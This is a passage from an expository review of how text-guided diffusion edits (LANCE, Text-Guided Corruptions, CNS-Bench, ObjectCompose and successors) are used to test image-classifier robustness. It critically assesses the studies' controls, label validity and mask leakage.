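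Two years after Instruct2Attack, *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) still described generating adversarial examples from language instructions as promising but not thoroughly explored. It found that the optimisation is unstable because a single instruction can produce many different images. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem by fixing the random seed. The 2026 survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed lists eighteen diffusion attacks on image models, but not Instruct2Attack. It does include an attack that saves memory by passing exact gradients back through the DiffPure defence one segment at a time, which lowered the defence's accuracy on ImageNet by a further 10 points. Nobody appears to have combined that technique with an instruction-guided editor.

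## LANCE and Text-Guided Corruptions: edits written without consulting the classifier

In Instruct2Attack, adding snow without the search lowered accuracy by less than six points, and the search caused the rest of the drop. In two other studies from 2023, the edit is written in words and applied without a search, and the classifier is run only on the finished image. Because the classifier doesn't influence the edit, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect the change that the words describe. But in LANCE, the first of the two, the drops are only a few points, and a small number of images spoiled in editing could produce them.

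### How LANCE edits a photograph

LANCE makes "counterfactual" images, which show the same scene with one thing changed. One photograph that Prabhu and colleagues use shows huskies pulling a sled, and ResNet-50 correctly labels it "dog sled".

BLIP-2 first writes a caption of at least 20 words, so that there are several things to change. The language model LLaMA-7B then rewrites the caption, changing only one of five things: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background, or the domain (the kind of picture, such as a photo, painting, or sculpture). In the sled example, it changes the subject from huskies to schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B for this task on about 600 sample edits from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

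A filter then uses Sentence-BERT, a model that represents texts as vectors, to compare the edit with the class name, and discards the edit if their meanings are too close. If the label were "dog", the filter should discard a change from "dog" to "cat". It also discards edits that nearly repeat the word they replace.

To edit the photograph, LANCE uses null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt, the caption-guided techniques described earlier. One setting needs care. During some share of the denoising steps, the program copies the original picture's self-attention maps, which record how its parts relate to one another. A new background needs less copying than a new collar. LANCE therefore tries six values for this share, from 0.4 to 0.9, and checks the results with CLIP, using

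similarity = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

where ΔI is the change in CLIP's vector for the image and ΔT the change in its vector for the caption. As in the filtering of InstructPix2Pix's training images, the picture should change in the same direction as the words. A final check requires the edited image to match the new caption better than the old one.

ResNet-50 no longer gets "dog sled" right when an edit replaces the huskies pulling the sled with schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training data. That is plausible, but ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" also fell when the new dogs belonged to other popular sled breeds, which rarity explains less well. ImageNet also has categories for schnauzers, so a classifier that labels the dogs instead of the sled isn't wrong about the picture. The original photograph has the same ambiguity, because Siberian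 husky is also a category. If ResNet-50 did label the schnauzers, the edit would still show that the breed affects which of two defensible answers it gives.

### Results on 781 edited images

For the main test, Prabhu and colleagues used the 15 ImageNet classes in Hard ImageNet, a benchmark of objects that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. The classes include dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski and the space bar of a keyboard. Each class has 50 validation photographs, and 781 edited images passed all the checks. The table gives the percentage of images for which the classifier's first choice was the original label.

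| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructed, caption unchanged | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| One random word replaced | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points, ViT-B 6.4, ConvNeXt 4.2 and CLIP 8.0. (CLIP serves here as a classifier by choosing the label whose text best matches the image.)

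The second row is the control that Instruct2Attack lacked. The editor inverts each photograph and regenerates it with its original caption, and no classifier loses more than 0.4 points. Encoding, inverting and decoding therefore don't cause the drops. They could still come from damage that occurs only when the caption changes, for instance when the editor forces a new object into the outline of an old one.

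The third row tests that possibility better, because the editor does make a change there, but to a word that the program picked at random. ConvNeXt lost nothing and ResNet-50 lost one point, so for these two the content of the edit seems to matter. CLIP lost 6.1 points, most of its eventual 8.0-point loss, possibly because CLIP also does the filtering. The program keeps an image only if CLIP's vector for it has moved toward the new caption, and then tests CLIP on the images that remain, so the edits were not chosen quite independently of this classifier.

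Prabhu and colleagues describe the LANCE images as harder than the random edits, and this holds for the classifiers' first choices. When the right label can be anywhere in the top five, the random edits hurt ResNet-50 and CLIP slightly more.

With so few images, chance could also account for some of the drops. If the two sets were independent samples, the drops would have standard errors of two to three points, and ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop would be only about twice its standard error. The two sets also differ in their mix of classes. LANCE produced many edits of swimming caps and few of hockey pucks, and the classifiers did especially badly on the edited swimming caps. Swimming caps count for more in the average over edited images than in the average over photographs, which may account for part of the drop. Weighting each photograph by its number of edits would have removed this effect.

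Prabhu and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors by measuring how much each kind of edit changed a classifier's confidence in the original label, whether up or down. Background edits changed it most, followed by changes of domain. They then grouped the edits within each class by meaning and found that ResNet-50 was sensitive to the colour of the background behind howler monkeys, to whether sunglasses appeared in a photo or a painting, and to the type of vehicle around a seat belt. Changing "photo" to "painting" lowered its accuracy in all fifteen classes except baseball player. A developer could test a pattern like this on real pictures. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that single images are weaker evidence. In one, ResNet-50 became less confident of a seat belt when the buckle turned from silver to gold.

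### The fifty images that people checked

Prabhu and colleagues checked the text and the pictures separately, starting with 500 caption edits, 100 of each type. LLaMA-7B had made the requested type of change in 89% of them, and was least reliable on adjectives (82%) and objects (84%). The label filter's decisions closely matched the researchers' own judgements, with 97.2% precision and 98.4% recall.

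Because the filter compares words, it can miss an edit that replaces the larger object to which the labeled object belongs. For a photograph labeled "space bar", LLaMA-7B replaced "typewriter" with "painting" in the caption. The edit passed because "painting" is far from "space bar" in meaning, even though a painting has no space bar. In another case, the typewriter became a stapler.

Fifteen outside volunteers judged a random sample of 50 edited images, ten per type of edit. They rated realism at 4.2 out of 5 and success in carrying out the edit at 3.7. Background edits had the lowest success score, 3.3, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. A mask confining the edit to the background should reduce this problem. Label consistency was 95% overall, ranging from 93% for domain and background edits to 99% for adjective edits.

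The question was whether the original label was still plausible for the new image. This is a lenient test, because someone who sees a blurry animal beside the words "howler monkey" may agree that it could be one, yet would not have named it unprompted. Other failures leave the label plausible but spoil the comparison with the original image. When the edit turned a woman in a miniskirt into a "middle-aged woman", the editor also changed her clothes, even though the miniskirt was the labeled object and should have stayed the same.

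Prabhu and colleagues argue that such failures are too rare to matter much. But a 5% loss of labels is about as large as the drops in accuracy. If v is 95%, the a/v bound from the first section bounds the accuracy on images that kept their label. Changed labels could explain the entire drop if label consistency is at or below the value in the last column.

| Classifier | Original photographs | LANCE edits | Possible accuracy on valid images | Changed labels could explain everything at |
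|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 74.01 | 72.6 to 77.9 | 92.7% or less |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 79.00 | 77.9 to 83.2 | 92.5% or less |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 81.18 | 80.2 to 85.5 | 95.0% or less |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 48.27 | 45.5 to 50.8 | 85.8% or less |

ConvNeXt's accuracy on valid images could be as high as 85.5%, slightly above its score on the original photographs, so changed labels could account for its whole drop. ResNet-50 and ViT-B would still lose at least two points, and CLIP more than five. If the classifiers instead kept giving the old label to every spoiled image, the true drops would be larger than the published ones, up to 10.7 points for CLIP.

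These figures treat the 95% label consistency as exact, but it is an estimate from only 50 images. Treating them as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 98%. Near the bottom of that range, changed labels could explain the accuracy drops of all four classifiers. That would be an extreme case, because it requires a classifier never to give the old label to an image whose label has changed, and a classifier that relies on surroundings sometimes will. Most of these classifiers probably do really lose a few points, but the human study is too small to establish this. Checking all 781 images would have been manageable.

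### A fixed list of prompts

Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, wrote their edits by hand. They sorted ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as animals, tools and food, because an edit that suits one group may be absurd for another. A metal hammer makes sense and a metal spaniel does not. For each group they listed suitable prompts in five domains:

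- drawing, such as "A pencil drawing of a [class]"
- weather, such as "A [class] in the fog"
- colour, "A [color name] [class]"
- texture, such as "A wooden [class]"
- context, such as "A [class] on the moon"

The editor is again null-text inversion. Mofayezi and Medghalchi chose 1,000 photographs, ten per class, and edited each with one randomly chosen prompt from every suitable domain. They tested 24 classifiers, from AlexNet of 2012 to recent transformers, and every classifier lost accuracy in every domain. Drawings lowered accuracy the most, by 26 to 35 points, while changes of context lowered it by 9 to 16. The table pairs six of the classifiers by their accuracy on the original photographs (second column) and gives the percentage points each lost in every domain. The first in each pair is a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring patches, and the second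 is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

| Classifier | Accuracy before editing | Lost to drawing | Lost to texture | Lost to colour | Lost to weather | Lost to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 74.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.1 | 31.5 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
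| ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 10.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.1 | 31.3 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Swin-B | 82.5 | 34.8 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 16.0 |

These drops are several times the size of LANCE's. The reason isn't obvious, because the prompts are more drastic but the study also has fewer safeguards. It reports no human check that the labels still fit the edited images, no filter on those images, and no reconstruction control. Mofayezi and Medghalchi count the lack of manual labeling as an advantage. They also assert, without supporting measurements, that the editor leaves the image undamaged when it can't carry out a prompt.

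The class name appears in every prompt, which should help to keep the object in the image. But including the name can't preserve the correct label when colour defines the class. ImageNet has separate categories for the red fox and the Arctic fox, so a prompt for a white red fox may produce a good picture of an Arctic fox.

Without a figure for v, the bound can only be used to calculate how many labels would have to change to explain each drop in accuracy. Changed labels could explain ResNet-50's entire drop under weather edits if 21% of those images had lost their label, and its entire drop under drawing edits if 45% had. If instead 93% of the labels survived, as LANCE's volunteers found for domain and background edits, ResNet-50's accuracy on valid images could be at most 62.5% for weather and 43.0% for drawings, far below the 73.3% baseline. The share of surviving labels may be lower here,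 however, because these images had not passed through several filters as LANCE's had.

A comparison with Instruct2Attack's benign edits is another reason for caution. "Make it in snow" lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 5.8 points there, while weather edits lowered it by 15.2 points here. The photographs differ, and the prompts here include fog, rain and ice as well as snow, but a difference this large could also come from the editor.

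The texture column may overstate the effect of texture. Its prompts exist only for furniture, tools and structures, while the accuracy before editing appears to cover all 1,000 photographs. The effect would look too large if tools are harder to classify than animals even without edits. Results for 100 animal photographs suggest this, since ResNet-50 classified 85% of them correctly before any edit, compared with 73.3% overall.

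### Do convolutional networks hold up better?

The table doesn't support a general rule about architecture, although Mofayezi and Medghalchi conclude that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers. The comparison between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B supports them, since ConvNeXt-B starts slightly lower and finishes ahead in all five domains. But in the top pair, ViT-B/32 loses less than ResNet-50 in every domain, and 7.5 points less on drawings. In the middle pair, the transformer is ahead on context, drawing and weather but behind on colour and texture. With 1,000 images at most, many of these gaps are not much larger than chance would produce.

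Later evidence suggests that training matters more than architecture. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on pictures with snow, fog, cartoon style and eleven other changes. They scored each classifier by how much its errors grew, relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. A plain ViT scored 0.926 and the convolutional ConvNeXt 0.686, which fits the earlier conclusion. But DeiT3, which has the same basic transformer design as the ViT and a newer training recipe, scored 0.610. However, ConvNeXt came out ahead of DeiT3 when Dünkel and colleagues corrected for accuracy on unchanged images.

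Mofayezi and Medghalchi also tested AugMix, which trains a classifier on mixtures of an image and heavily altered copies of it. This training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.0% to 48.0% on drawings and from 73.3% to 75.6% on the original photographs.

### Labels fade as the change grows stronger

*CNS-Bench*, which generates its pictures instead of editing photographs, is even more useful for what it shows about labels. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion for each change to each of 100 classes. They multiplied the adapter by a scale s, so that raising s could turn light snow into heavy snow in the same scene.

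They labeled a sample of these pictures for two changes, snow and cartoon style. They began with 2,966 pictures that had a recognizable object at scale 0, accepted the easy ones automatically, and gave each of the rest to two annotators. The class was still visible in 98.0% of pictures at scale 1, 92.4% at scale 1.5, 84.2% at scale 2 and 71.1% at scale 2.5.

In a separate check, people could clearly see the change itself in only 24% of images at scale 1, but in 84% at scale 2.5. So the settings that reliably preserve the label often produce a change that people can hardly see, while the settings that produce obvious snow bury or redraw a good part of the objects. Other generators may balance the two better. Still, if only 71% of the unfiltered weather edits of 2023 kept their labels, that would be enough to explain ResNet-50's whole drop in the earlier table.

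Filtering out edited images that have lost their class helps, but it can introduce bias. Dünkel and colleagues compared a filter that relies on CLIP's match between image and text with one that also compares the edited image with the original. Both removed about 90% of the images that had lost their class, but the first also removed 36% of the good images, compared with 12% for the second. The first filter tended to remove difficult images, which made the classifier look more robust than it was. In a sample of 300 images that passed the second filter, people found 3 without the right class. LANCE also relies on CLIP checks, so its filters may have hidden some real failures, while edited images that had lost their class created false ones.

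Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated weather with real weather, as an editor-based study needs to do. They trained a ResNet-50 on ten categories from OOD-CV, which includes photographs taken in bad weather. Its accuracy on generated weather stayed around 95% up to scale 1.5 and then began to fall. Its accuracy on real photographs taken in snow was 70.3%. Generated snow was thus easier than real snow, the opposite of what we would expect if artefacts caused most of the errors. But the real photographs are also smaller, noisier and more often partly blocked, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weather.

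Many classifiers failed suddenly on cartoons at about scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that one explanation is ImageNet's "comic book" category. The same ambiguity may have exaggerated the accuracy drop from drawing prompts in the 2023 study, where a classifier could name the medium instead of the object.

### Training on the edited images

If an edit exposes a real weakness, training on similar edits should help with real pictures. Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, tested this with LANCE's pipeline and four of its classes: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt and ski. They retrained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, but only the final layer, which turns an image's features into scores for the labels. To limit forgetting, they then mixed the old and new weights:

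final weights = 0.7 · old + 0.3 · retrained

They compared the result with the unchanged classifier and with one retrained on ordinary alterations such as flips, crops and changes in brightness. The most informative test used a new set of difficult real photographs, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five. The table gives the change in accuracy after each kind of retraining, in percentage points relative to the original classifier.

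| Classifier and training images | Dog sled | Howler monkey | Seat belt | Ski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary alterations | −5.7 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-50, LANCE edits | 0.0 | +10.5 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary alterations | +1.1 | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.3 |
| DenseNet-121, LANCE edits | +4.6 | +3.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| VGG-16, ordinary alterations | +4.3 | −3.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
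| VGG-16, LANCE edits | +1.4 | +3.8 | +4.3 | +1.5 |

Training on the edits beat training on ordinary alterations in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. The average gain over the original classifier was 3.0 percentage points, much of it from the howler monkey class. Many of the published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 65 to 80 photographs per class, where one photograph changes the accuracy by more than a point. VGG-16's gain on skis would then amount to one more photograph classified correctly.

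A more basic problem with the design is that the table covers only the four classes that Li and colleagues were trying to improve. A final layer that had learned to rank "howler monkey" higher for every picture would also score better on howler monkeys. Results on the other 996 classes would show whether this happened, though the top-five measure makes it harder to notice.

Before retraining, ResNet-50's top-five accuracy on howler monkeys fell from 82.67% on the photographs to 40.39% on the edits. The original LANCE study found average top-five drops of only 2.6 to 3.6 points across fifteen classes. Li and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so it is hard to tell whether the larger drop reflects a severe weakness in the classifier or many edits that no longer show a howler monkey.

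Dünkel and colleagues have better evidence that generated images can help. They retrained a ResNet-50 on equal parts of ImageNet photographs and their own filtered pictures, then tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of existing paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Accuracy rose from 27.34% to 37.57%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, in a test that covered all the classes, it fell modestly, from 80.15% to 78.11%. What the classifier learned from the generated pictures carried over to pictures made by people, which would be unlikely if the generated pictures contained little besides artefacts. However, the gain comes mainly from style, so it is little evidence about snow.

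Two other methods from 2025 check generated images before training on them. *DDB* edits selected regions of training images to create rare combinations, then discards bad results with the help of a classifier's predictions. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a teacher gives feedback on the generated images.

### A successor that does consult a classifier

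Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, change captions as LANCE does, but generate new pictures instead of editing a photograph. They start from "a photo of a dragonfly", and a language model proposes ten variations that add a second object, change the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting. A second language model discards captions whose wording is too improbable. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, generates one picture from each remaining caption, and an object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly. ResNet-50 then classifies the remaining pictures, and the program keeps the one with the highest loss, meaning the one for which ResNet-50 gives the right label the lowest probability.

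The winning caption starts the next round. The dragonfly first appears against a blurred pond, then among tiny orbiting planets, then on a porcelain teacup. On ImageNet classes, four classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Sivakumar and colleagues also ran LANCE's released code, in one version letting ResNet-50 choose the hardest edit. Their own images were harder to classify than LANCE's on most of the datasets after the first round and on all of them by the third. Three rounds took 1.68 minutes per image, compared with 19.35 minutes for a LANCE edit.

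The control for artefacts is a set of pictures generated from the plain caption. Accuracy on these fell by no more than 1%, so the synthetic look alone has little effect on accuracy. But the control doesn't account for selecting the worst of ten pictures. Each new caption comes with new random noise, so the worst of ten would be harder to classify than an average one even if all ten had the same caption. A fairer control would generate ten dragonfly pictures from the plain caption and keep the one with the highest loss.

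In a larger human check than LANCE's, seven people looked at 699 pictures, generated without the detector so that its decisions could be compared with theirs. The detector would have passed 79 pictures that didn't contain the labeled object and rejected 99 that did. Its precision was 84%, so about 16% of the pictures it passes don't contain the labeled object, three times the rate that LANCE's volunteers reported. Selecting for the highest loss may raise this rate, since a picture with no dragonfly in it is likely to get a high loss for "dragonfly".

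With v at 84%, the upper bound on accuracy for valid images is 91.7% after the first round and 28.6% after the third. Changed labels could therefore explain any drop after the first round, but they can't explain the drop after the third unless they are far more common in the final images than in the sample.

Sivakumar and colleagues also repeated the search with six different classifiers and looked for additions that all six selected as hardest. Hot-air balloons were the most common, in 569 pictures. Three classifiers not used in the selection were 11.9 points less accurate on these than on other variations of the same source, so the effect isn't specific to one classifier, and the words clearly matter. The kind of error remains uncertain because ImageNet has a category for balloons, and a classifier that answers "balloon" may have named something that is in the picture.

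## ObjectCompose: changing only the background

LANCE's background edits sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) uses a mask to keep the editor from changing the object. A segmentation model outlines the labeled object, and a diffusion model repaints everything outside the outline to fit a text prompt. If the mask works, the label stays correct for any prompt, and nobody has to check thousands of pictures.

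Changing the background with plain prompts lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers by 3 to 16 percentage points. Optimising the background to fool one of the seven lowered their average accuracy from 97.71% to 21.65%, and changes to the correct label can explain little of that drop. However, the mask does not fully protect the object from editing, and this matters most for the smaller drops.

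### Repainting around a mask

The first stage, which Malik and colleagues call the conditioning module, takes a photograph and its label and returns a mask and a caption. The mask comes from FastSAM, a variant of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) that needs less compute. FastSAM outlines whatever a prompt specifies, and here the prompt is the class name. The caption comes from BLIP-2, which LANCE also uses.

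The second stage is an inpainting model, a version of Stable Diffusion trained to fill in missing parts of a picture. The missing part is usually a hole, but here it is everything except the object. The model takes 20 denoising steps, with the guidance

ẽ = e(–, image, mask) + 7.5 · [e(text, image, mask) − e(–, image, mask)]

Both predictions use the photograph and the mask, so the factor of 7.5 amplifies only the effect of the text. This model lacks InstructPix2Pix's second scale, which controls how closely the output follows the photograph.

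The study compares four kinds of prompt:

- the class name, as in "This is a picture of a [class]"
- the caption that BLIP-2 wrote for the original photograph
- a colour: a "vivid" red, green, blue or colorful background
- a texture, from plain "textures in the background" to "distorted textures"

The caption describes roughly the original scene, so it serves as a control for the repainting itself. Describing the setting also partly prevents the model from spreading a small object into its surroundings, which it tends to do when the prompt gives only the object's class name.

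### Plain and optimised backgrounds compared

Malik and colleagues started with about 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that a group of seven classifiers mostly got right. They removed those without a clear boundary between object and background, such as mountain tents, and those with poor masks. This left 5,505 photographs from 582 classes, a set they call ImageNet-B. Because optimisation is slow, they ran the full comparison on 1,000 of these. The table gives accuracy in percent. The seven classifiers in the fourth column were used to choose the photographs, so their accuracy starts high. EVA-CLIP is a later version of CLIP with more stable training. The averages for CLIP and EVA-CLIP each cover seven models.

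| Background | ViT-T | ResNet-50 | Average of seven classifiers | CLIP average | EVA-CLIP average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5 | 98.5 | 97.71 | 77.43 | 91.74 |
| Class name | 90.5 | 96.7 | 94.70 | 81.59 | 91.66 |
| Caption | 85.5 | 93.9 | 91.08 | 71.49 | 83.97 |
| Colour | 67.1 | 88.2 | 83.37 | 59.14 | 80.55 |
| Texture | 64.7 | 85.5 | 81.55 | 58.88 | 80.10 |
| Optimised, starting from the caption | 18.4 | 2.0 | 21.65 | 32.87 | 64.19 |

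The colour and texture rows report the worst of four prompts. The choice of prompt makes little difference for colours. On the full set of 5,505 photographs, the seven classifiers averaged close to 88% accuracy on red, green and blue, and 85.19% on "colorful". Accuracy varied more across textures, from 88.96% for plain textures to 80.23% for distorted ones.

Repainting the original scene from its own caption already lowers accuracy by 6.6 points, nearly half the drop for the worst colour. LANCE's reconstructions hardly lowered accuracy, but they reproduced the old background, whereas the inpainting model invents a new one. So the drop for a red background isn't all due to the colour.

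In another of the study's controls, Malik and colleagues blanked out the background, and the seven classifiers averaged 84.35% accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs, almost the same as their 83.37% on the worst colour. A vivid background seems to lower accuracy about as much as no background. That would make sense if the classifiers lose accuracy mainly because the familiar surroundings are gone, and the colour itself does little to mislead them.

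### When the background contains the answer

CLIP's accuracy rises by four points when the prompt is the class name. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the diffusion model encodes its prompts with CLIP's own text encoder. Their supplementary results support a simpler explanation, which is that the class name probably makes the diffusion model paint more of the object, or things that usually accompany it, into the background. When they blanked out the object and ran the CLIP models on what was left, the predicted class was right for 20.10% of original backgrounds, 24.62% of caption backgrounds and 34.59% of class-name backgrounds, but only 6.34% of colour backgrounds. The blanked-out area still shows the object's outline, but the outline is the same in every case.

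When the prompt names the class, the label is certain to stay correct, but the new background contains extra clues that make the test too easy. The three-point drop for these prompts therefore understates how much the seven classifiers depend on context.

### Optimising the latent and the embedding

The adversarial version starts from the caption and searches two things at once, the latent z and the text embedding e. It maximises

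L(z, e) = −log p(original label | image made from z and e)

where p is the probability that ResNet-50 gives the original label. The program first denoises as usual to an intermediate point, time step 4 of 20. It then finishes the picture from there, shows it to ResNet-50, and uses the gradient to adjust both z and e. It repeats this 30 times. Instruct2Attack has a penalty for moving too far from the photograph, but this loss has none. Only the mask limits the change.

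The caption row of the table shows the benign edit for this attack. The seven classifiers lose 76 points in total, of which repainting from the caption accounts for under 7 and the search for the rest. Most of the damage also transfers to the six classifiers that the search did not use, which average 90.6% accuracy on caption backgrounds and 24.9% on optimised ones.

The supplement to *ObjectCompose* reports results for each part of the search separately. Optimising only the embedding, a kind of attack covered in a later section, left an average accuracy of 37.1%, and optimising only the latent left 35.1%. Optimising the latent is far more effective against ResNet-50 itself, leaving 1.6% accuracy compared with 19.0% for the embedding. On the other six classifiers, each method leaves about 40%, and combining them lowers accuracy to 25%.

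Very little of this is human-readable. The caption is an ordinary sentence, but it describes the starting point, where the classifiers were still right nine times out of ten. The latent never corresponded to words, and the optimised embedding may not either. Anyone who wants to know what kind of background fools ResNet-50 has to look at the pictures and guess.

### How many objects survived

Malik and colleagues report no study in which people relabeled the images, but their results for DINOv2 can serve as a substitute. DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a large curated collection of unlabeled images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its largest version, with extra tokens called registers, recognised most of the objects in the edited images. If it seldom predicts an object that isn't there, its accuracy is a lower bound on the share of valid labels, v, and the a/v bound then gives the highest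 accuracy the seven classifiers could have on valid images. The first three rows of the table use all 5,505 photographs, on which the seven averaged 98.25% accuracy before editing, and the last row uses the 1,000.

| Background | Average of seven classifiers | DINOv2 | Highest possible average on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 92.13 | 95.02 | 97.0 |
| Colour | 85.19 | 94.64 | 90.0 |
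| Texture | 80.23 | 93.97 | 85.4 |
| Optimised | 21.65 | 84.50 | 25.6 |

Changed labels could explain most of the drop for captions, only part of the drop for colours and textures, and hardly any of the drop for optimised backgrounds.

DINOv2 might be identifying the class from the background. With the object blanked out, it still predicted the correct class for 52.4% of caption backgrounds, compared with under 10% for colours and textures. If it did equally well on optimised images whose object had gone, about two thirds of the images would still have to show the object for it to reach 84.5% overall. The seven classifiers' average accuracy on those images could then be no higher than 32%, so they do misclassify many objects that are still there.

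It is still unclear whether the new scene or an artefact causes these errors. Adversarially trained classifiers resist faint noise, but one such ResNet-50 scored 83.2% on the original photographs, 79.0% on caption backgrounds and only 18.1% on the optimised ones, so faint noise is unlikely to be the main cause. This classifier also dropped to 53.2% on plain colours, a loss of 30 points, compared with 10 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Training against noise seems to have made it more dependent on backgrounds.

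### Where the mask leaks

An inpainting model learns to complete pictures, and an object surrounded by blank space can look like something that needs completing. Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, call the result "object expansion". They outlined each object with SAM before and after repainting, then measured

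expansion = area(new outline ∪ old outline) − area(old outline)

Stable Inpainting 2.0, from the model family that ObjectCompose uses, enlarged objects in ImageNet photographs by an average of 12% of the whole picture's area. The change was usually something like longer table legs, but in one example a bench became a bed. Furniture, food and kitchen objects grew most, and animals and sports equipment grew least. Giving the model the mask as an additional control signal cut the growth to 4%.

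Malik and colleagues knew of the problem. They kept only photographs in which the object covers a significant area and enlarged the masks slightly, which also makes it harder for a textured background to camouflage the object. These steps should help, but one of their tables suggests that the problem remained. They ran FastSAM again on the edited images and measured the overlap between its outlines and the original masks, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The overlap was at least 0.8 for 89.65% of colour backgrounds, but only 69.56% of caption backgrounds and 64.92% of class-name backgrounds. They attribute the low scores to FastSAM's failures, which must explain some of them. But overlap is lowest for the prompts that usually name the object, which would be expected if the editing model were extending the object or painting a second one.

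The pixels can change even inside the object's outline. Hugging Face's *Text-guided image-inpainting*, the documentation of the library on which ObjectCompose builds, warns that its inpainting programs generally alter the protected area too, and explains how to paste the original pixels back. The published ObjectCompose algorithm decodes the finished latent and gives the whole picture to the classifier without this step.

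This probably does little harm for plain prompts. It is more serious for the optimised version, because z covers the entire picture and the algorithm doesn't exclude the object's positions from the search. Some of the "adversarial background" may therefore lie on the object.

Malik and colleagues tested whether LANCE had damaged the objects in its images by blanking out the backgrounds. Average accuracy on what remained was 71.57%, compared with 84.35% for the original photographs. They conclude, reasonably, that LANCE had distorted the objects. They don't report the same test for their own images, which would have shown how well the mask works.

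### Objects that nobody asked for

A mask can't stop the model from painting another object beside the labeled one. For example, the model may add a toaster when it repaints a kitchen, which causes the same scoring problem as the teddy bear that GPT-4 proposed for Instruct2Attack.

Malik and colleagues argue that this rarely happens. The largest EVA-CLIP model scored 95.84% on the original photographs and 88.33% on colour backgrounds. When they changed the text it matches images against, for example from "a photo of a fish" to "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", accuracy on colour backgrounds rose to 92.95%. They also looked through the remaining errors and found that most came from complicated patterns, not extra objects.

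The test shows that mentioning the background helps EVA-CLIP to discount it. It doesn't test for extra objects, since an image could match the new wording better and still contain a toaster. It also covers colour backgrounds, where a model has the least reason to paint objects, whereas captions name things. *ObjectCompose* does not report how many caption backgrounds contain another ImageNet category.

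Their results for object detectors suggest that it may be a fair number. They edited 1,127 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined every object of certain kinds. Mask R-CNN finds and outlines objects, and its score, average precision (AP), falls when it misses an object or reports one that isn't in the annotations. The classifiers in the table were trained on COCO photographs, and the correct answer for each picture is the object with the largest outlined area.

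| Background | Average accuracy of classifiers | Mask R-CNN, AP for outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.21 | 56.29 |
| Caption | 85.67 | 44.75 |
| Colour | 66.66 | 45.09 |
| Texture | 63.99 | 43.07 |
| Optimised | 58.68 | 34.91 |

Caption backgrounds barely affect the classifiers, but they lower the detector's score as much as colours do. New objects in the backgrounds could explain this, because a detector loses points for correctly finding an extra chair. Other explanations are possible, such as expanded objects that no longer fit their outlines. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026), a study of detectors, reports that its first approach, repainting backgrounds with an image-to-image model, produced extraneous objects, as well as blurry transitions and scenes that made no sense.

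Malik and colleagues conclude that detectors are more robust to new backgrounds than classifiers are. The table isn't enough to establish this, because AP and accuracy are different scales and the search optimised its images against a classifier's features, not against the detector.

They also had BLIP-2 caption the edited images and compared these captions with those of the originals. Similarity was 0.84 with caption backgrounds, 0.66 with colour backgrounds and 0.62 with optimised backgrounds. But a lower score need not mean that BLIP-2 made an error, because a good caption of a dog against vivid red should differ from a caption of the same dog on a lawn.

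### Unlikely backgrounds

Few real photographs show a dog against a wall of distorted textures. The correct label is still "dog", but a classifier's failure on such an image is weak evidence of how it will do on photographs that someone might actually take. Liao and Chen (2025), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, choose replacement backgrounds by how far they are in meaning from the original image. They try to balance varied backgrounds with consistent human annotations, which suggests that people also agree less about some of the stranger combinations.

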